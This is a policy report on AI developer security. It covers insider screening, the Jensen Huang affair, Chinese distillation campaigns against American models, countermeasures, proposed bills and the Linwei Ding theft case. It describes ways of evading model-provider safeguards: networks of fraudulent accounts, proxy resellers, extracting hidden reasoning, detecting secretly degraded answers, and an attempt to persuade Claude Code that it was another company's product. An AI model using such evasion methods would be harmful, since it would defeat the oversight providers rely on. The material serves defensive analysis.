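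A developer can make every new remote employee collect their laptop in person and show identification. It can also search for remote-control software and for several company laptops at one address. The FBI can supply addresses and aliases from other cases. The checks should be the same for everyone. Demanding extra documents only from people who seem foreign can break immigration law, and would miss impostors who have stolen the identities of Americans.

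### Access, outside work and monitoring

Limiting access to those who need it reduces the harm any one person can do, so the company doesn't have to guess who might be disloyal. Access can expire when a project ends, which spares managers from singling anyone out. Barring Chinese-born researchers from the best projects would be discrimination even if their pay stayed the same. Export law sometimes requires a licence before foreign staff may see a particular technology, but it does not justify a wider ban. Agencies can help by telling a developer which methods foreign services are looking for, so it can restrict a few projects and leave the rest open.

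All staff should regularly disclose paid consulting, stakes in start-ups, foreign grants and talent contracts. Those in sensitive jobs should also disclose close relationships with people at customers, suppliers or rivals. A developer could ask the FBI about an unfamiliar consulting firm, since American officials have identified one that was a front for China's military. Developers should usually respond to an honest disclosure by setting a condition, such as not consulting on the same subject, because staff will hide their outside work if they expect to lose their jobs over it. California, where several frontier developers are based, bars employers from demanding passwords to personal social media accounts. It also forbids discrimination based on marital status or sexual orientation, so questions about relationships should cover only conflicts of interest.

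Monitoring software compares what people copy with what they and their colleagues normally copy. If a researcher who opens 20 files a day opens 2,000 on the night before a holiday, someone should ask why. Counting files will not catch every theft. Linwei Ding got past Google's controls by pasting text into a note-taking program before he uploaded it. Agencies can supply technical signs to look for, such as storage accounts a foreign intelligence service has used before.

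American law mostly lets a company monitor its own devices and accounts, especially if staff have agreed to it. California requires larger companies to tell staff what data they collect, and European law requires monitoring to be proportionate. Reading only foreign employees' logs would be discriminatory. A whistleblower's copying may at first look just like a thief's, and security teams must allow for this because federal law protects an employee who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime.

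### How often screening accuses the wrong person

Researchers have little evidence on how well screening catches real spies, because known spies are rare and employers seldom share their records. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council calculated how a lie-detector test would perform on 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed greater accuracy than it expected such tests to achieve in practice.

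| How the test is set | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To accuse few innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the second, it is one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. Any screening for something so rare will produce similar results unless it is extremely accurate. In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests.

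Published results can also overstate how well monitoring software works. Researchers often test it on artificial records created by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, and one widely used set simulates 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious. The share of thieves at real companies is presumably far smaller. At a developer with 5,000 staff and five thieves, software that caught four thieves and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 54 people, 50 of them innocent. If it wrongly flagged that many every working day, the security team would face about 12,500 false alarms a year.

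Treating nationality as a sign of guilt would not solve this problem. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 staff came from one country and that, on a very unfavourable assumption, they included four of the five thieves. The other 996 would still be innocent. Anyone who watched only that group would miss the fifth thief, and a foreign intelligence service that noticed could recruit from the remaining 4,000 staff.

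Many alerts have ordinary explanations, such as a backup or a new assignment, so the company should first check the facts and, usually, talk privately with the employee. A second reviewer who doesn't know the employee's name or nationality could judge the logs before anyone restricts the employee's access. This would also help the company show that it had treated people equally.

### Travel, approaches and departures

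Before a risky trip, a developer can lend an employee a blank laptop with no access to weights or research notes, then inspect it afterwards. Such precautions should depend on the destination and on what the traveller knows. A French engineer attending a conference in Shanghai may need the same precautions as a Chinese colleague visiting their parents there. The colleague may face more pressure through relatives and should get advice about it, but barring employees of one nationality from visiting family would probably break discrimination law. The FBI can brief travellers beforehand and take reports of unusual contacts afterwards.

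Staff need to know whom to tell about a suspicious approach, and that reporting it promptly will not count against them. The GE Aviation case shows why an AI developer should involve the FBI early. In 2017 a GE engineer accepted an invitation to speak at a Chinese university, where he met Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was using a false name. After the FBI and GE found out, the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu asked for a list of the files on his work laptop, and GE helped prepare a doctored one. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. If GE had just dismissed the engineer, investigators might have lost their chance to catch Xu.

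When someone leaves, the company should end their access at once, collect their devices and review what they copied in their last weeks. In 2018 an Apple engineer who worked on self-driving cars resigned and said he planned to join a Chinese electric-car company. Apple reviewed his network activity, found it was much higher than usual and told the FBI, which arrested him at San Jose airport before a flight to China. He later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The case appears to have been commercial theft, but the same check would work against an agent of a foreign state.

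A developer can remind departing employees of their duty of confidentiality, but it usually can't control where they work next. California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Under federal trade-secret law, a judge may restrict someone's new job only on evidence that they threaten to misuse what they know, not merely because they know it. If the company has such evidence, the FBI can act much faster than a civil court, especially when the person is about to leave the country.

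### An unproven suspicion: the Jensen Huang affair

All these procedures are harder to apply to a chief executive, because the people who run them usually report to the chief executive. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, faced this problem in November 2026. The press reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese national whom American officials reportedly suspected of working with Chinese intelligence. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. By 10 November, President Trump had confirmed that the FBI was investigating and said he expected Jensen Huang to be in "good shape", according to *Here's What Trump Said About The FBI Probing NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (Lilly, 2026).

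Jensen Huang resigned two days later. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), the Associated Press said it could not independently confirm the reports about Alice Huang, or a New York Times report of another affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Nvidia's chair then said the board did not intend to bring him back. Days later, on 23 November, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

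The most serious allegation is that Alice Huang herself is a Chinese intelligence asset. Slashdot's *Huang Says He Had Security Clearance But Did Not Report His Affair* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that the US government believes this, and that American intelligence agencies had determined she was in contact with China's top spy agency. The public can't examine the evidence, and being in contact with a spy agency doesn't mean working for it. China's government called the allegations "purely unsubstantiated", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as CEO of Nvidia*. Sources cited in CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* say the Justice Department is investigating her for possible violations of foreign-agent law, separately from an older inquiry into AI exports to China.

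Jensen Huang told lawmakers that he did not believe she was a spy (WXYZ, *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks*, 2026). He also said that he did not believe he had given her sensitive data, and that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he accepted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export law.

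A Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This counts in his favour, but it covers only the evidence the department had then, and other inquiries were still under way. In its summary of closed interviews, a House committee found that he and Nvidia's general counsel appeared to contradict each other on several issues (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*). The committee had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not judge how serious the contradictions were.

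The failure to disclose the relationship is much better established, because he admitted it. He told senators that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board. He also acknowledged that he had held a security clearance and had not reported his relationship with Alice Huang to the government, although clearance holders must report close and continuing contact with foreign nationals. He said his lawyers had advised him he did not have to disclose it. According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony raises questions about possible legal fallout*, legal experts thought he would probably avoid indictment but could lose his clearance.

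In its statement on the reinstatement, Nvidia said that the board was satisfied with his candour and, based on input from senior levels of the US government, was confident that his return posed "no national security risk". A committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, was still investigating. The board had also formed a committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia was looking for a chief compliance officer.

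Using independent directors was sensible, since they do not report to the chief executive. Reinstating him before they had finished is harder to defend. The board could have kept him on leave, or let him return with limited access and no part in decisions about Megaspeed. The government's input may have drawn on intelligence the directors could not get elsewhere, but the administration also wanted him back. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Outsiders can't tell how much of the government's advice was risk assessment and how much was political support.

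Permanently removing him on security grounds would have been unfair too, because nobody has publicly shown that he passed on a secret or knew of any link to Chinese intelligence. The board could judge his failure to disclose the relationship without settling either question. A rule that managers must report close relationships with customers' staff would have covered his relationship with Alice Huang while she worked for Megaspeed, whatever her nationality. The board could then have kept him out of dealings with Megaspeed years before anyone had to decide whether she was a spy.

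American officials might also have prevented some of the trouble by warning Nvidia's CEO. He told senators that they never did, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton's *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (2026). Trump has also denied being warned about the woman, but Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026) reports that people with knowledge of US intelligence told the New York Times that Trump had been warned at least twice. An agency that suspects an executive's partner has a reason to keep quiet, because the executive might tell the partner and ruin the investigation. It could still advise all senior managers at important companies to report close relationships with people at customers and suppliers, without revealing whom it was watching.

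## Stopping the copying of models through public access

A developer that sells access to a model has to send the model's answers to strangers. A rival can train its own model on those answers, a method called distillation, and so copy some of the original's abilities without an insider or a break-in. American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect answers on a very large scale. There is good evidence that this copying happens, but much less on how far it explains the quality of Chinese models.

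### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A company that wanted its own model to write better software might go about it like this:

1. It prepares 100,000 programming tasks, perhaps by asking a model for variations on a few hundred.
2. It sends them to the teacher through the application programming interface (API), the connection that lets customers' software use a model, and saves the answers.
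3. It runs the programs it gets back and throws away those that fail.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.

In the fourth step, the student receives a task and the start of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability *q* to the word the teacher wrote next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty of −log *q*, summed over every word. The penalty for a word is about 4.6 if the student gave it a 1 percent chance, and about 0.7 if the student gave it a 50 percent chance. After many millions of adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even on similar tasks that were not in the collection.

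A company can also use the teacher without copying its answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an American think tank, describes how the teacher can find errors and duplicates in data the company already has, or grade the student. The student attempts a hard problem many times, the teacher scores each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. Grading is most useful for work that only a capable model can judge, such as moving a large program into another programming language.

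The most valuable answers include the teacher model's chain of thought, the step-by-step working it produces before its final answer. The student model learns much more about how to solve other problems from this working than from the final answer alone.

Distillation transfers much less than a theft of the weights would. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own training, but doesn't let it steal a model wholesale. The student model improves mainly at whatever its developer asked the teacher model about, and its own size and earlier training still limit it. According to Asia Times, the White House conceded in April 2026 that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

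Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. This is plausible, because the copier decides which answers to train on and has little reason to include refusals, though it could add safeguards of its own.

Distillation is a common technique. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, according to CNAS. Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and Toner told senators that most people in the field accept this if the result won't compete with the original.

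### What developers and agencies have disclosed

In a memo to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get round its restrictions by using third-party routers that masked where requests came from (Taipei Times, 2026). It also said that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI cautiously described its evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts" (Defense One, 2026). The same day, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its Gemini model's reasoning, but did not name who was behind it.

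Anthropic followed on 23 February with much more detail. It attributed 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind completed answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

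Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had observed. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, but the claims are specific and concern traffic on Anthropic's own systems, which it is well placed to observe. Its statements about what the copying achieved deserve more caution, since it uses them to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

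The White House accusation that Feith cited to Congress came on 23 April, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, called the campaigns "industrial-scale" but named no companies. He promised to share information about the campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

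By July, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026), so Moonshot had at most six weeks to use Fable's answers. That would have been enough time to refine K3 but hardly enough to build it. Moonshot's own website ranked K3 behind Fable.

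The NSA, CISA and FBI gave the fullest official account in a joint advisory, AA26-251A, issued on 8 September. They named six companies and said these had taken "billions of tokens" (the word fragments that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table combines Anthropic's counts, where it has given them, with the agencies' allegations as reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

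| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Took reasoning, legal and other skills from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model, and tried to persuade Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product |
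| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models' customer service and multi-step work |
| StepFun | – | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve coding, through pools of employees' accounts |
| Z.AI | – | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning |

The agencies also called the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 misleading, because it left out the cost of data acquired by distillation. According to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory, DeepSeek's campaign supplied training data for both V3 and its reasoning model R1, and the American models it targeted included GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either of those models existed, so it can't have used them for the original V3 or R1, though it may have used them for later versions. Earlier GPT-4 models, also listed as targets,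 fit the dates better.

### Resellers and the question of state involvement

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so customers there turn to resellers. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that resell access to American models at a fraction of the official price and hide where requests come from. CNAS found that many run on two free Chinese programs, One-API and New-API, and route traffic through servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. Sellers advertise openly on shopping sites such as Taobao, where the leading Claude reseller has made more than 50,000 sales. One large service, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses.

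Most of these customers probably want help with coding or translation. A reseller can hide the copying by mixing it with their ordinary requests in the same accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account Anthropic banned. The agencies also describe systems that strip identifying details from requests, pick the cheapest route to a model and switch routes if a provider blocks one.

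The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not mean that Chinese officials ordered the copying, paid for it or helped with it, so on the published evidence this is not state-backed theft. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present the awareness as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes a little further and describes a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct.

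CNAS points out that some transfer-station traffic crosses the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which are state-controlled and subject to China's National Intelligence Law. This makes it more likely that officials knew about the campaigns, but it is weak evidence of who started them, because most internet traffic leaving China crosses such networks. Toner recommended using law enforcement and intelligence collection to find out whether the companies involved were coordinating and whether the government was helping them. Emails or memos would be much better evidence of this than traffic logs.

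### How much of the Chinese models' ability this explains

The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the named companies' strategy. Five months earlier, Toner had testified that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that this was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. She thought several other factors were at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists. The agencies may have seen intelligence that she had not, but their published claims mostly concern what the companies took rather than how much it helped them, which was the point she doubted.

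CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of R1's training where the model learns from worked examples. CNAS concludes that the copied data, even divided among three companies, would exceed R1's worked examples "by orders of magnitude".

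That comparison overstates the case, especially for DeepSeek. If the three companies had taken equal shares, each would have collected 8 to 21 times R1's set by Lambert's estimate, but their shares were unequal. DeepSeek made fewer than 1 percent of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it would have collected about 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens from Claude, less than the set CNAS uses for comparison. MiniMax would have collected well over 100 billion, so distillation could explain much more of its progress than of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek may also have taken data that nobody detected, or data from other providers.

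These quantities are also small compared with the trillions of words used in the first phase of a model's training. A company that relied on distillation would still need that data, the chips to process it and engineers to run the training. Distilled answers have the most effect in the later phases, when a developer turns a model that can continue a text into one that reasons, writes code and uses tools.

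In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' output competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had mostly copied its style. They closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. The researchers concluded that a better underlying model would help more than further imitation.

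DeepSeek reported a much stronger effect in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained one of Alibaba's open models, with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without R1's examples. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had full access to its reasoning, which an outsider using Claude normally lacks. The result shows that a fairly small collection of good reasoning can greatly improve a capable model, at least in a subject like mathematics where answers are easy to check.

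Neither study measures what Chinese companies gained from American models. CNAS explains that this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the companies has the data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding and trail further behind on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to focus on commercially useful skills.

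CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a fierce market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. That shows the copying is worth its price, but the price is low. 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million at an illustrative $10 per million, and resellers charge less than the official rate. A developer spending hundreds of millions on a model would find that worthwhile even to gain only a few weeks. But some Chinese researchers see a deeper dependence. Wang Xiang of Fudan University wrote in April 2026 that the country's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

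The evidence best supports the view that distillation speeds up the later stages of training, helps some companies far more than others, and depends on skills and equipment they already have. If so, stopping it completely would widen the American lead somewhat but would not remove Chinese competition. It might also not affect companies that never use an American model, because they can learn from the open models of Chinese rivals that have distilled one.

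### Identity checks, limits and detection

A provider can check who is making a request, where it comes from, how the account behaves and what the prompts contain. Transfer stations can disguise the first three, but they cannot hide the prompts, because the model has to process them to answer.

Identity checks work best where false accounts are easiest to create. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. A provider could also ask large customers for company records and a verified payment method. But a reseller can buy real people's credentials, and strict checks on everyone would drive away honest customers who just want to try a model.

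Rate limits cap how many requests an account may send. They can stop heavy use by a single account, but the campaigns spread their requests across so many accounts that each one's use stays low. Alibaba allegedly made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over six weeks, an average of about 27 per account per day. Many programmers send more than that, so a daily limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have blocked many paying customers.

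Providers can detect more copying by comparing accounts. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. It gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of linked accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. The three agencies also advise watching for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately instead of building up gradually, as a normal customer would.

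This method works less well when a copier splits the work among several sellers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, Amazon promises not to share the customer's inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to whichever model suits the customer, do so using their own credentials. Each company may therefore see only a harmless fragment. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, which would let companies spot matches without showing each other what customers wrote. Developers already exchange some warnings, but doubts about antitrust law hold them back. The NSA could help by telling them which organisations are behind particular false identities.

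### Hidden reasoning

Because reasoning is good training material, many American developers hide their models' chains of thought or show customers only a summary. Copiers try to recover the reasoning, for example by using DeepSeek's method of asking a model for the reasoning behind a finished answer. The result might differ from the model's actual reasoning, but a student model can learn from any reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

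A provider can train its model to refuse requests to reveal its reasoning, or use software to detect them. Both measures also catch teachers and auditors, who have good reasons to ask a model to explain itself. Even a perfect system would prevent customers from checking how the model reached conclusions they are paying for. Hiding the reasoning also does little to stop a copier that asks Claude only to score its student model's answers, since the copier doesn't need to see Claude's reasoning.

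### Altering answers without telling the customer

The most contentious advice in the September advisory is that providers should change the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them, because suspects who knew would switch to another account. Providers might reduce the depth of reasoning, reach the right answer by a different path or vary the style. The agencies do want providers to tell legitimate safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change.

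Detecting copiers runs into the same problem as screening staff for spies, since honest customers vastly outnumber copiers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to copiers. Its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest accounts. Of the roughly 68,000 accounts it flags, 18,000 belong to copiers and 49,900 to honest customers, so only 27 percent are flagged correctly. The table compares this detector with two better systems.

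| System | Copiers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 18,000 | 49,900 | 27% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 18,000 | 4,990 | 78% |
| First system, then a second check that confirms 90% of copiers and 5% of honest customers | 16,200 | 2,495 | 87% |

With the first system, a provider that followed the agencies' advice would secretly give worse answers to nearly 50,000 honest customers. These might include a hospital processing thousands of records or a company comparing several models, since high-volume, repetitive use looks most like copying. They couldn't appeal because they wouldn't know it was happening. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* makes the same objection, and SecureWorld adds that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their provider is giving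 them worse answers.

The second check in the table is assumed to make different mistakes from the first. A detector that looks at prompts and a reviewer who checks payment records might meet that condition, but two programs that both count requests would not.

Secrecy may also be less useful than the agencies suppose. A copier can detect a drop in quality by sending the same task through two unconnected accounts and comparing the answers, or by using programming problems whose solutions it can test automatically. It can then change accounts, just as it would if the provider had disclosed the drop.

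The possible changes also differ in how much they harm an honest customer. A different but correct explanation does very little harm, so a provider could reasonably send one on suspicion alone. Shallower reasoning could leave a bug in the customer's software, so a provider should confirm its suspicion before sending it. By then, the provider would usually have enough evidence to suspend the account openly and let the customer dispute the decision.

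Toner warned that many measures against distillation would block legitimate use, and that focusing narrowly on distillation could take staff away from detecting cyberattacks. She preferred defences that address several kinds of misuse at once. Identity checks and detection across accounts do this, because hackers and fraudsters can use the same networks of false accounts. Altering a model's answers, by contrast, mostly protects the developer's market.

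### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

American developers call covert distillation theft of intellectual property. Their strongest argument is that it breaks their terms of service, which forbid customers to use a model's answers to build competing models. Toner called the campaigns a contractual violation for that reason. She added that if distillation let a company recreate a rival's training data, it might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

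A trade-secret claim over a model's answers is difficult because the developer sells them to anyone who pays. The model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because the developer takes steps to conceal it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls the trade-secret question novel and says the law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the copiers used false credentials. CNAS suggests wire fraud as well. Both arguments rest on how the copiers gained access, so they would apply whether or not anyone owns a model's answers.

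The definitions in use also mix conduct with nationality. CNAS counts extraction as "adversarial" only if it serves a foreign adversary or entities under its control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it more broadly, to include malicious actors anywhere. By CNAS's definition, a French company that used the same false accounts would not be committing adversarial distillation, though Anthropic would have the same complaint against it.

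The US government does not object to distillation itself. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation and condemned only large-scale, covert copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) observed that this distinction could let Washington act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

China's government rejects the accusation. Its embassy called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September a spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. The denials do not address the account data. The companies could address it by explaining what their staff were using Claude for, or by publishing the sources of their training data.

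Many critics also see hypocrisy. American developers trained their own models on text and images from across the internet, often without permission, and authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for it. After Anthropic's disclosure in February, Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival model Grok, accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale".

Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of false accounts to get past deliberate barriers, and that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. The first point is strong, because using false identities is wrong whatever one thinks about ownership. The second shows a real difference in remedies, but not that the developers treated authors fairly. Just Security ultimately relies on national security, arguing that the copied abilities could reach China's armed forces. A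 government can act on that ground without deciding who behaved better, but it then has less reason to call the copying theft.

### Bills and proposed penalties

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities that have extracted abilities from American models and the networks that supplied their accounts. It would publish their names, report any help they got from governments, and update the findings every year for three years.

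Officials would also have to vote on whether to put the named companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The president could freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security supports that discretion, because a threat the president can withdraw gives a company a reason to stop. The assessment could be as valuable as the penalties, since it would have to address how much each company depends on distillation, and so far the public has had to rely mainly on the accusers' accounts.

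The Taipei journalist 何 (2026) reported several objections to the bill in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Its definition of extraction relies heavily on violations of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a developer could extend federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also think officials could put a company on the public list based on an American rival's claims, and want a published summary of the evidence for each entry. Both changes would make the law fairer without protecting the campaigns that Anthropic described.

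In October, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct NIST to define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing such attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Pat Harrigan, the Republican sponsor, said that foreign rivals could stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 percent of American spending, but the evidence on distillation's effect doesn't establish his estimate. The guidance would help smaller developers most, because the largest already have their own detection teams.

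Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the first bill and the government to put the Chinese developers involved on the Entity List. Supporters had hoped to attach H.R. 8283 to the annual defence act. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

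The administration could act without a new law, but researchers disagree about whom it should penalise first. Just Security would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, and would freeze their assets only if they kept copying. CNAS would begin by freezing the resellers' assets and barring American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. Resellers can reopen under new names more easily than a developer with a well-known model can. But listing a developer might not stop the copying. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not treat answers sent through an API as controlled exports, so an American provider could still lawfully serve a listed company. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would close that gap.

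## After a theft: prosecution and sanctions

After someone steals a developer's secrets, the government can prosecute the thief or impose sanctions on companies that benefited, and the developer can sue. These measures can't make the information secret again, but they may stop the thief from passing it on and deter others. The fullest public record of how they work comes from the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets.

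### Two crimes in one Act

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, which lawyers call by their section numbers. For either, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or possessed it without permission. The crimes differ mainly in the defendant's purpose. The table follows the wording of the charges in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding, and the penalties come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

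| | Section 1831, economic espionage | Section 1832, theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | A foreign government, its instrumentality or its agent | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any kind | Economic |
| What the thief must intend or know | That the theft will benefit that government or body | That the theft will injure the owner; the thief must also intend the economic benefit |
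| Maximum for one person, per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

"Instrumentality" covers any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A state-owned cloud company would count, but an ordinary private start-up would not.

A thief's purpose can also change after the theft. Suppose an engineer copies an unpublished training method to get a job at a private company, and only starts looking for state customers six months later. On its own, the copying is ordinary theft. Sending the method to those customers would be a new offence, because the Act covers sending as well as copying. But if, much as in Ding's case, the engineer only discusses a future product with them, prosecutors have to show that the engineer already meant to benefit the state when copying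 the files.

### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about Google's own AI chips, its systems for linking thousands of chips together, and its network cards. The secrets he took were about this technology and did not include any model's weights.

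On 21 May 2022 he began pasting text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. The Wire China's report on the trial counts 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 by July. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed details that Google's monitoring software relied on, such as a document's author and original folder. This series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023.

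Press reports and official statements give very different figures for what he took, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files alleged in the original 2024 indictment |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files alleged in the 2025 indictment |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he transferred in 2022 and 2023, by the government's count at trial |
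| 2,425 pages | Pages that the government said contained trade secrets |
| 105 documents | Documents that the government called trade secrets |
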